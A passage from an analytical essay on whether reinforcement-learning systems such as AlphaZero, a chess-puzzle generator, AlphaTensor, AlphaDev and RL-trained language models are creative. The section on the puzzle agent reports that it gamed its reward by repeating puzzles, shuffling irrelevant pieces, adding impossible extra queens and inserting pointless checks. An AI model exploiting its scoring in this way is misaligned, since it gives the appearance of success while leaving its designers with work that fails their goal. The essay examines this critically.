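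Grandmasters particularly admired AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices, in which it gave up pawns or pieces for more active play without any quick checkmate in sight.

### Ten players rewarded for being different

AlphaZero still fails on some puzzles that people can solve. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (*Diversifying AI*, 2023) suspected that a single program settles on one good way to play and then plays badly in positions that did not come up in training. They trained a team of ten players that share one network, with an extra input that identifies the player.

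To measure how much the players differ, they average the positions from each player's games. This gives a list of numbers that records how often each kind of piece stands on each square, and how long the player keeps the right to castle. Nine of the players earn a bonus for positions that move their own list away from that of the most similar teammate. The bonus includes the factor

1 − (d ÷ ℓ)³

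where d is the distance between the two lists and ℓ is a target distance that the researchers chose. At half the target distance the factor is 0.875, and at the target it is zero. Beyond the target it turns negative and pulls the player back, which keeps the players from becoming different at the expense of good chess. The remaining player, player 0, gets no bonus and trains only to win.

The players developed different habits, such as castling early or late. But in the eight popular openings that Zahavy and colleagues examined most closely, grandmasters had already played every move the team chose. The bonus rewards a player for differing from its teammates, even if people have played the same moves for centuries.

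For a puzzle, each player searches the position separately, and the program then picks one player's answer without access to the solution. Zahavy and colleagues mostly used a rule that takes the players whose estimates of the result are within a small margin of the highest and picks the one with the lowest estimate. This is more cautious than picking the player with the highest estimate, because the highest of ten estimates is likely to be too optimistic.

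The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with 100 million simulations per position. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players got it right.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Player the team picked | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (15 puzzles) | 30 | 42 | 42 | 53 |
| Penrose (53) | 45 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66 | 68 | 78 | 84 |
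| Lichess (560) | 94 | 96 | 98 | 99 |

The second set includes positions by the physicist Roger Penrose, who has argued that human creativity is not entirely algorithmic. In his best-known position, Black has far more pieces but cannot use them, and White draws by keeping its king on white squares. A program passed if its estimate of the result was close enough to the truth, so it did not have to find a move.

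On this set, the team solved only two or three more positions than AlphaZero. Player 0, which got no bonus for being different, did just as well, perhaps because the shared network had learned from more varied games. Zahavy and colleagues trained only one AlphaZero and one team at this scale, so the gap could also be due to luck. Stockfish 15, a leading chess engine, solved 57% of the positions.

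The results on the Hard Talkchess set are better evidence for diversity, because the player the team picked solved 78% of the puzzles, while player 0 solved 68%. But the team gets ten attempts at each puzzle, which could explain some of its success. Zahavy and colleagues checked this on the Lichess puzzles by letting player 0 repeat its search with different random seeds, and the varied team still solved more.

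They also tested whether a program can learn to judge Penrose's positions. In a smaller training set-up, whose results are not comparable with those in the table, they let AlphaZero start practice games from the puzzle positions without showing it the solutions. It then judged 96% of the Penrose set correctly. When they held back a random third of the set from training, it judged 88% of those positions correctly. But when they held back one of Penrose's two positions and all its variations, it managed only 12%. AlphaZero can therefore learn these positions by trial and error, but what it learned from one family hardly carried over to the other.

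Zahavy and colleagues describe their approach as a kind of creativity through diversity. Diversity is better understood as a means to creativity, because it is a property of the group, and a diverse group can include solutions that aren't creative. A player that moves a rook to an odd square for no good reason makes the team more diverse, but the move isn't creative. Separately trained AlphaZeros also solved more puzzles together than one did alone, though nobody had rewarded them for differing, so chance differences in training can produce useful variety.

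The team found correct solutions to more puzzles than its selection rule did. On the Challenge set, at least one player solved 53% of the puzzles, but the rule picked a right answer for only 42%.

### Scoring a puzzle

Feng and several members of the same group later scored individual creations. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compose chess positions in which one side has a single winning or saving line. Each action adds a symbol to a text description of the board, and the network is rewarded when the description is complete. The network first learned from 4.4 million puzzles that the chess site Lichess had extracted from human games. It needed this initial training because reinforcement learning from random weights never produced a legal position.

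A position earned 1 point if it passed tests of uniqueness, counter-intuitiveness and novelty, 0 if it was legal but failed any of these tests, and −2 if it was illegal.

For a puzzle's solution to count as unique, the best move must beat the second best by at least 0.5 on a scale of winning chances that runs from −1 to 1. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test and gives the formula for the scale. By that formula, if the second-best move leaves the game level, the best move must give an advantage of about three pawns.

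The counter-intuitiveness score is

0.8 × d ÷ 50 − 0.1 × c ÷ 9

where d is the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the best move, up to 50, and c is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. The score must exceed 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish needs a depth of 7 to find it, but a move that takes a queen passes only from a depth of 13, since taking a queen is the first thing most players would consider.

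This score measures surprise relative to a specific observer, a chess engine given little time to calculate. Feng and colleagues fitted its weights to 84 positions that they had sorted by hand into counter-intuitive and ordinary ones. On 41 further positions, the score ranked the counter-intuitive ones first fairly well, with an average precision of 0.74 out of 1. Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, it correlated with difficulty at 0.34 but with popularity among players at only 0.02, so puzzles that take an engine a long time to solve are apparently no more likely to please people.

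The novelty test counted the symbols that had to change to turn one board into another, which is roughly the number of pieces that differ. A new puzzle had to differ by at least 6 symbols from the others in its batch and from a sample of earlier ones, and its solution had to start with a different move. A third check excluded positions that were too predictable for the network generating them. These checks compared each puzzle mainly with the program's own output, so a puzzle could pass even if a composer had published a very similar one.

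### How the agent exploited the formulas

Like the boat, the puzzle agent found ways to score that its designers did not want. Without the novelty test, it learned to produce the same good puzzle repeatedly. When the researchers required the boards to differ, it rearranged irrelevant pieces and kept the same solution, so they began comparing solutions too. It also added surplus queens and knights, until more than 30% of its positions contained more pieces than a chess set provides. Withholding the reward for such positions reduced their share to about 5%. In some puzzles, the defender had a series of pointless checks, which made the position harder for an engine but no more interesting.

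Feng and colleagues also penalised the network for drifting too far from what it had learned from Lichess, and mixed real puzzles into the training. With these safeguards, the share of positions that passed both the uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness tests rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% among the Lichess puzzles. The share with a unique solution hardly changed, so nearly all the gain came from counter-intuitiveness. By Ritchie's standard, which counts a program's whole output, 2.5% is still a low success rate, but a computer can discard the failures with little computation.

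### What the experts thought

Eight strong players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3, without knowing where each puzzle came from:

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Hand-picked booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| RL, picked automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Lichess, picked automatically | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

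Feng and colleagues write that experts found their puzzles more creative than those in books. This is true only of the puzzles in the booklet, which led by 0.09, a small margin for a sample of ten puzzles. Experienced players had chosen them from the highest-scoring candidates, which came from RL and several other methods. The puzzles that the computer picked from the RL agent's output scored lower than the book puzzles. They scored higher than the Lichess puzzles, which the computer had picked in the same way, so training produced puzzles that people could recognise as more creative.

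All forty puzzles had passed the formulas for uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness, yet their average creativity ratings ranged from 1.70 to 2.48. The experts were therefore judging much that the formulas don't measure. One puzzle in the booklet may show what that is. White gives check with a move that leaves both rooks undefended. After Black takes one, White makes a quiet queen move to the corner and gives up the other rook too. The queen and a bishop then have an unstoppable attack. Search depth can indicate that the first move is hard to find, but not that the queen and bishop are exactly enough for the attack to succeed.

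Three well-known experts, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, also reviewed the booklet and, according to Feng and colleagues, praised its creativity. Avni and Levitt are not entirely independent judges, because some of the positions used to tune the formula and many of the themes used to choose the booklet's puzzles came from their books.

### When a criterion becomes a target

A test of creativity is less informative once an agent has trained on it. If a composer's puzzle takes Stockfish a long time to solve, that is some evidence of an unusual idea. The same result from an agent trained for thousands of steps to delay Stockfish mainly shows that the training worked.

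Training can also improve one criterion at the expense of another. Selkee's group built a different puzzle generator, which lets users ask for a theme such as a sacrifice, and trained it by reinforcement in two ways:

| Training | Unique solution | Counter-intuitive, among the unique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 43.7% | 0.93% | 0.41% |
| First run | 38.0% | 2.23% | 0.85% |
| Second run | 66.2% | 0.36% | 0.23% |

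The first run made surprising puzzles more common, but their solutions became more alike. In the second run, Selkee and colleagues partly specified the winning move in advance, which forced the solutions to vary. The generator became much better at producing a sound puzzle on the requested theme, which was their main goal, but fewer of its puzzles were surprising enough to pass. The average counter-intuitiveness score rose slightly among puzzles that were unique and on theme. That average would be a poor measure of creativity, which depends on the rare outstanding puzzle.

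Qualities that the formula doesn't measure can disappear altogether. Some classic checkmate patterns, such as Anastasia's mate, are missing from the puzzles that Feng's RL agent composed. No examples of these patterns in its training data had scored as counter-intuitive, so the agent could earn no reward by composing them.

Adding more formulas doesn't fully solve this. Feng and colleagues wrote programs to detect themes from chess literature, including the "attacking withdrawal", in which a piece retreats to attack. The detector flagged a rook that had retreated only to prevent checkmate. After they corrected this, it flagged a knight move that was a genuine attacking withdrawal but had little to do with the point of the puzzle. They found no way to define when a theme is central to a puzzle. Human experts also disagree about puzzles in which the king marches across the board, which some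 admire and others see as only a lot of calculation.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero and tried to teach them to people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can pass on to help someone else solve a task.

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a second list, v, and that multiplying the matching entries and adding them up, written v · z, shows how strongly the concept is present. They compare the line of play that the search preferred with lines it rejected, and look for the simplest v for which

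v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected) at every step

If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. To find difficult positions, the researchers chose ones where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

About 17 in every 1,000 of the resulting candidates passed two tests. The first was whether a concept was teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the second test, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the network's responses to AlphaZero's own games, and again from its responses to human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

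A concept that passes is unusual compared with a sample of human games, but someone may still have thought of it before. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can drive it away, then retreats it to a square it could have reached at once. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew this way of provoking a pawn. The newer element is how White later uses the pawn's advance, which weakens the position of Black's king. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and carry on developing pieces. Without that weakness, White would lose. A grandmaster who had played the bishop directly to its final square called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis.

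Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Converted from percentages, their scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lessons to 24 afterwards. All four improved, but two of them by only one or two puzzles, and the second set may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but played another, which counted as a failure. On one concept, which involved valuing space above material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson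 but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play odd moves, and guessed accordingly. Schut and colleagues did run the necessary control on their student networks, and those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on examples of the concept. In a similar test for people, half the grandmasters would learn one concept and half another, and then all of them would be tested on both.

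### Is a teachable idea better evidence than a winning move?

Schut and colleagues' results are better evidence of flexibility than any one brilliant move, which may depend on a quirk of the position or on more calculation than any person could do. If a grandmaster can study a few examples and then find the right move in a new position, the examples probably have something general in common. Schut and colleagues also found that AlphaZero solved more puzzles on known strategic themes when they altered its intermediate numbers in the direction of the matching concept. For those themes at least, the concepts they extract affect how AlphaZero plays and are not just patterns the researchers read into it.

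The fact that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero is weaker evidence of creativity as a whole. Beginners' tactics are easy to teach but no longer new. People can also learn from something that has no ideas, just as a new pigment can change how they paint. AlphaZero did more than a pigment, since it tried out plans and kept the ones that won, but Schut and colleagues picked out the concept and chose the examples, and the grandmasters worked out what the examples had in common.

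Requiring ideas to be teachable may also exclude the most original ones. The filter removed every idea that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from a small set of examples, and an idea far from anything people know might well fail that test even if it helped win games.

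## Faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and sorting

Experts have less room to disagree about whether a method for multiplying matrices is creative than about whether a chess puzzle is. Anyone can confirm that the method works by multiplying out the algebra, then count the multiplications it uses and compare that number with the published record. These checks largely settle whether the method is new and valuable, so the dispute is about how the method was found and whether a result can count as creative if a much simpler program can also reach it.

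### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. When two 2×2 matrices A and B are multiplied in the usual way, each of the four entries of the result C is a sum of two products, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. That takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a way to do it with seven:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
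- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of C are then

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

For example, m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel and leave c₁₂.

Strassen's method uses many more additions than the usual one, but it saves time when the entries are themselves large matrices, which take much longer to multiply than to add. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, applying it ten times takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

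Multiplying two 2×2 matrices provably takes at least seven multiplications. For 3×3 matrices, the best known method uses 23, which Julian Laderman achieved in 1976, but mathematicians have proved only that at least 19 are needed.

### Multiplication as a game for one player

In October 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, an RL agent that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) treats the search as a game. The state of the game is a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products belong in which entry of the result. For 2×2 matrices the grid has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, and eight of them start with a 1, one for each product in the usual method.

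A move consists of three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The first list gives the combination of entries of A to use, the second gives the combination of entries of B to multiply it by, and the third gives the entries of C that receive the product. Together the lists define a simple tensor, u ⊗ v ⊗ w, in which each cell is the product of one number from each list. The game subtracts it from the state:

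S(t) = S(t−1) − u(t) ⊗ v(t) ⊗ w(t)

When every cell is zero, the moves add up to the original tensor, so they form a correct multiplication method with one multiplication per move. The agent loses one point per move, so Strassen's method scores −7 and the usual one −8. If the agent reaches the move limit before every cell is zero, it receives an extra penalty based on an estimate of how many more moves the remainder could need.

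AlphaTensor plays this game with a neural network and a tree search derived from AlphaZero's. Most matrix sizes allow more than a trillion moves at each step, so the network proposes only a sample of them. The search also deliberately uses optimistic estimates of the final score. These would be too risky against an opponent, but this game has no opponent or randomness, and only the best attempt matters.

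AlphaTensor's best-known result is for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. It found a method that uses 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. It also rediscovered Strassen's and Laderman's methods, and found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. Researchers had previously known only one, which applies Strassen's method twice.

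According to Google DeepMind (2022), AlphaTensor started without any knowledge of existing methods and ended up "surpassing the realm of human intuition". The designers did supply a good deal of other knowledge:

- They limited the numbers in a move to a small set, such as −2 to 2.
- They built a network suited to tensors, whose output does not depend on the order of the rows and columns.
- They generated 5 million solved examples by choosing random moves and adding them up, which is easy, whereas recovering the moves from the sum is very hard.
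- They restated each problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms, so that the agent needed to succeed in only one of them.

Training AlphaTensor on the solved examples and the real problem together worked much better than training it on either alone. The examples were random, so AlphaTensor was not copying known methods, but its designers had given it a lot of information about what a solution looks like.

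### A random walk that did as well

Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer replied with *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story* (2022), whose title uses the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors. The paper gives a method for multiplying 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's, and a different 4×4 method with 47.

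They explained their technique two months later. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, start from a method that already works and keep changing it at random in ways that cannot break it. One such change, a flip, applies to any two multiplications that share a factor. In the usual 2×2 method, a₁₁b₁₁ goes into c₁₁ and a₁₁b₁₂ goes into c₁₂. A flip replaces them with

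- a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂), which goes into c₁₁
- a₁₁b₁₂, which goes into c₁₂ and is subtracted from c₁₁

The unwanted a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₁ cancels, so the answer is still right. In general,

A ⊗ B ⊗ C + A ⊗ B′ ⊗ C′ = A ⊗ (B + B′) ⊗ C + A ⊗ B′ ⊗ (C′ − C)

A flip leaves the number of multiplications unchanged. But after many flips, the method may contain three multiplications such as a × b, a × b′ and a × (b + b′). The third is the sum of the other two, so the program can drop it.

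The program does not learn and has no estimate of which flips are promising. It takes 100 million steps within minutes and needs almost no memory. For 3×3 matrices, more than 95% of walks that started from the usual method reached Laderman's 23 multiplications within 10 million steps. For larger matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer ran many walks and restarted from the best methods they had found so far.

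| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before 2022 | AlphaTensor | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

The 95 is the only result in the table that required starting from AlphaTensor's method. The walk got down only to 97 multiplications from the usual method, but it reached 95 within seconds from AlphaTensor's, which uses 96.

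### The record since then

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary system in which a language model, rather than random mutation, changes the programs. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions. AlphaEvolve does not use RL in the way the earlier cases did.

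The 48-multiplication method came from a search program that the language model helped write, not directly from the language model. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve received a minimal code skeleton and designed many parts of this program, which searches for multiplication methods by gradual numerical improvement. One set of changes took 15 mutations. People often have to do more than supply a skeleton. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

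Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a change of coordinates that lets AlphaEvolve's method use ordinary fractions instead of complex numbers. They also note that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve. As of October 2026, the fewest multiplications known for 4×4 matrices is 47 modulo 2 and 48 in any arithmetic that allows division by 2.

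A method that uses 48 multiplications instead of 49 can still need more operations in total. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced the other operations in the new 48-multiplication method, mostly additions, from 315 to 204. A refined version of Strassen's method needs 156 alongside its 49 multiplications, and the usual method needs 48 alongside its 64. For two 4×4 matrices of plain numbers, the usual method therefore needs far fewer operations in total, 112 compared with 205 for Strassen's and 252 for the new method. The new method has an advantage only when the entries are large blocks.

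Flips have remained competitive. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) used them to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 one with 115 multiplications. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reduced the number of multiplications for 9×9 matrices from 498 to 486. For 3×3 matrices the record is still 23, and researchers have turned to reducing the number of additions, which papers cited in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) lower from 60 to 52. These records are all for small matrices; for very large ones, the number of operations grows as a power of their width. In November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint claiming that the lowest possible power is 9/4. The preprint came with only a partial machine-checked proof, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

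### One instruction fewer

DeepMind used a similar game to look for faster ways to sort short lists. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, an agent that writes programs in assembly language, where each instruction is an elementary step for the processor. Each move adds an instruction, such as "copy this value" or "compare these two". The reward depends on whether the program sorts its test lists correctly and on how short or fast it is.

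AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. It saved the instruction in a step that computes the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier comparison ensures that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B must be the smallest of the three. The human version included C anyway, which required one more instruction. AlphaDev also reduced the program for five numbers from 43 instructions to 42, but did not improve on the 28-instruction program for four.

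Engineers translated the results into C++ and added them to libc++, a widely used standard library. It was the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The new code sorted lists of five numbers up to 70% faster, and lists of more than 250,000 about 1.7% faster, since sorting a long list involves sorting many short ones. Removing one instruction out of 43 cannot explain a 70% gain, most of which probably comes from avoiding conditional jumps, which slow a processor down when it predicts the wrong next instruction.

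Google DeepMind (2023) presented the results as surpassing algorithms that scientists and engineers had "honed" over decades. Simpler methods soon produced similar results. Within days Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed GPT-4 the longer program for sorting three numbers, and it suggested deleting the same instruction that AlphaDev had left out. GPT-4's task was much easier, because it was given a working program, while AlphaDev started with an empty one. Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack later found short sorting programs by enumeration, which builds up programs systematically and abandons the unpromising ones.

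Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a random search that mutates programs. When both started from nothing, AlphaDev did consistently better, though it examined at most 12 million programs and the random search examined up to 31 trillion. When the random search started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on lists of fixed length and needed less computing.

### Does a plain search rule out creativity?

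These rivals suggest a simple argument against calling the agents creative. A random walk has no ideas, and it found a 4×4 method with 47 multiplications, so finding one takes no creativity and AlphaTensor was not creative when it did so.

The conclusion does not follow. Gaut's thief opens the safe by trying every code, but a detective might work out the code from the owner's diary. The random walk refutes the claim that AlphaTensor must have had special insight because nobody could have found the method without it, but it is not evidence of how AlphaTensor found the method.

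The argument that a result isn't creative if a random walk can reach it is too broad, because it would also rule out two of the most admired human discoveries in the theory of algorithms. Kauers and Moosbauer worked modulo 2 and counted methods as the same if they differed only by a symmetry. They found that Strassen's method is eight steps from the usual one, and that the part of the map containing both has only 272 methods. *Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication* (Chen and Kauers, 2025) shows that flips also lead to a method that Anatoly Karatsuba discovered in 1960. To multiply a + bx by c + dx, Karatsuba's method computes ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), then subtracts the first two products from the third to get the middle coefficient, ad + bc. This takes three multiplications instead of four.

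One could reply that Strassen did not take a random walk, and that he also saw a use for his seven products. He applied them to blocks and showed that the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows more slowly than the cube of their width, which is why saving one multiplication in eight matters. The walk finds the seven products but not this use for them. This is a good reply, but it abandons the original argument, because it defends Strassen by what he did and understood, and we can then ask what AlphaTensor did and understood.

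"Plain" search also depends on how its steps are designed. A 4×4 method with 47 multiplications modulo 2 is a choice of 47 simple tensors from about 280 trillion, which allows roughly 10⁶²⁰ combinations, far too many for any computer to check. The search succeeds because every flip turns one correct method into another, so it never spends time on the overwhelming majority of combinations that do not work. Kauers and Moosbauer had that idea, and they also proved that there is essentially no other way to replace two multiplications at a time. Their result is good evidence that the problem does not require a learning agent, but it may still require ingenuity, since much of theirs went into defining a flip.

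### Being first, and at what cost

AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm came first, which makes it historically creative in Boden's terms, if it was creative at all. But coming first is little evidence of how an algorithm was found. If Kauers and Moosbauer had published a week earlier, AlphaTensor's training would have been exactly the same. Similarly, the earlier announcement of a result like AlphaEvolve's weakens AlphaEvolve's claim to a record, but it does not change how AlphaEvolve found its method, unless the language model's training data included that result.

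A later success is not always a fair test, however, because the searcher may benefit from knowing the earlier result. Someone who knows that 47 multiplications are possible has a reason to keep looking below 49. The walk that reached 95 multiplications started from AlphaTensor's method, and Papailiopoulos knew that the sorting program contained an instruction that could be removed. In a fair test, the rival starts from the same information as the agent. The flip-graph search for 4×4 matrices meets this condition because it began with the usual 64 multiplications.

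How much a program had to search is more informative than whether it found the answer first, because the number of candidates it examined shows how well its search was guided. AlphaDev has an advantage here, since it examined millions of programs while the random search examined trillions. The case for AlphaTensor is weaker. It trained for about a week on 64 cores of Google's specialised chips while 1,600 further processes played games, yet the random walk matched or beat its results for most sizes on far less sophisticated equipment. The comparison is not exact, because one AlphaTensor agent learned all the sizes up to 5×5 together, but it suggests that learning was a computationally inefficient way to solve this problem.

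People may learn nothing from a search even if it succeeds or takes little computing power. The research group Epoch AI lists finding a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 48 multiplications among its open problems. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* warns that someone might solve this problem merely by using more computing power, "yielding no mathematical insight".

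The best evidence that AlphaTensor did more than set a record is that some of what it learned carried over from one problem to another. Fawzi and colleagues found that an agent trained on many matrix sizes at once did better than agents trained on one, so it had learned something that applied to several sizes. They could also change the goal by adding a reward for speed on a particular chip. AlphaTensor then found methods that ran faster on that chip than Strassen's, though they did less well on a different one. Each change of goal required new training, so the flexibility is more in the learning method than in the finished agent.

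Another AlphaTensor result led to a general method. In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. AlphaTensor found ways to multiply such a matrix by a single column of numbers for widths from 3 to 6. Fawzi and colleagues noticed that these four solutions shared a structure, extended it to every width n and proved that it always works. The resulting method uses (n − 1)(n + 2) ÷ 2 multiplications, compared with about n² for the earlier one, so a matrix of width 10 takes 54 instead of about 100.

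## Language models trained by reinforcement, and new mathematics

AlphaTensor learned from random examples and its own attempts, so it had no published multiplication methods to copy. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on much of what people have written, including a great deal of mathematics. If it then produces a new proof, the ideas could have come from that text, from reinforcement learning or from a person who guided it. Researchers have argued since 2025 about what reinforcement learning adds. In 2026, language models began to solve famous open problems.

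### Rewarding the right answer

Developers first train a base model to predict how a text continues. They then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody has to grade the reasoning or supply a worked solution.

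In one widely used method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets the score

(r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

where r is that attempt's own reward. Training makes text with a positive score more likely and text with a negative score less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the right attempt scores +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

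A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. A model that never solves the problem earns no reward for it, so training on that problem alone can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. For this reason, some researchers suspect that RL makes rare solutions frequent without creating new ones.

They test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

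pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A high pass@256 with a low pass@1 means that the model can produce the solution but rarely does.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and after RL it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

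### What the base model could already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version with 128 attempts.

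The table follows a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, through one training run. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

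Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. Of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

They conclude that RL teaches these models no new ways to reason, but their figures support a weaker claim. In a comparison of six RL algorithms on an easier set of problems, all six trained models solved slightly more problems within 256 attempts (pass@256) than the base model did, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. RL multiplied this model's success rate on a single attempt but barely changed its pass@256, which fell slightly with longer training.

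By contrast, training on a stronger model's written solutions raised a small model's success at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Their test can therefore detect new abilities when a model acquires them.

They also explain why language models might differ from agents that play Go or Atari games. Those agents can start from random play because they have few actions to choose from. A language model has so many possible texts to choose from that, if trained from scratch, it would almost never earn a reward. It needs the base model's habits to get started, but those habits then limit what it tries.

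### Lucky guesses and longer training

A high pass@k can also reflect luck. Answers in the competition that Yue and colleagues used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of about 64%.

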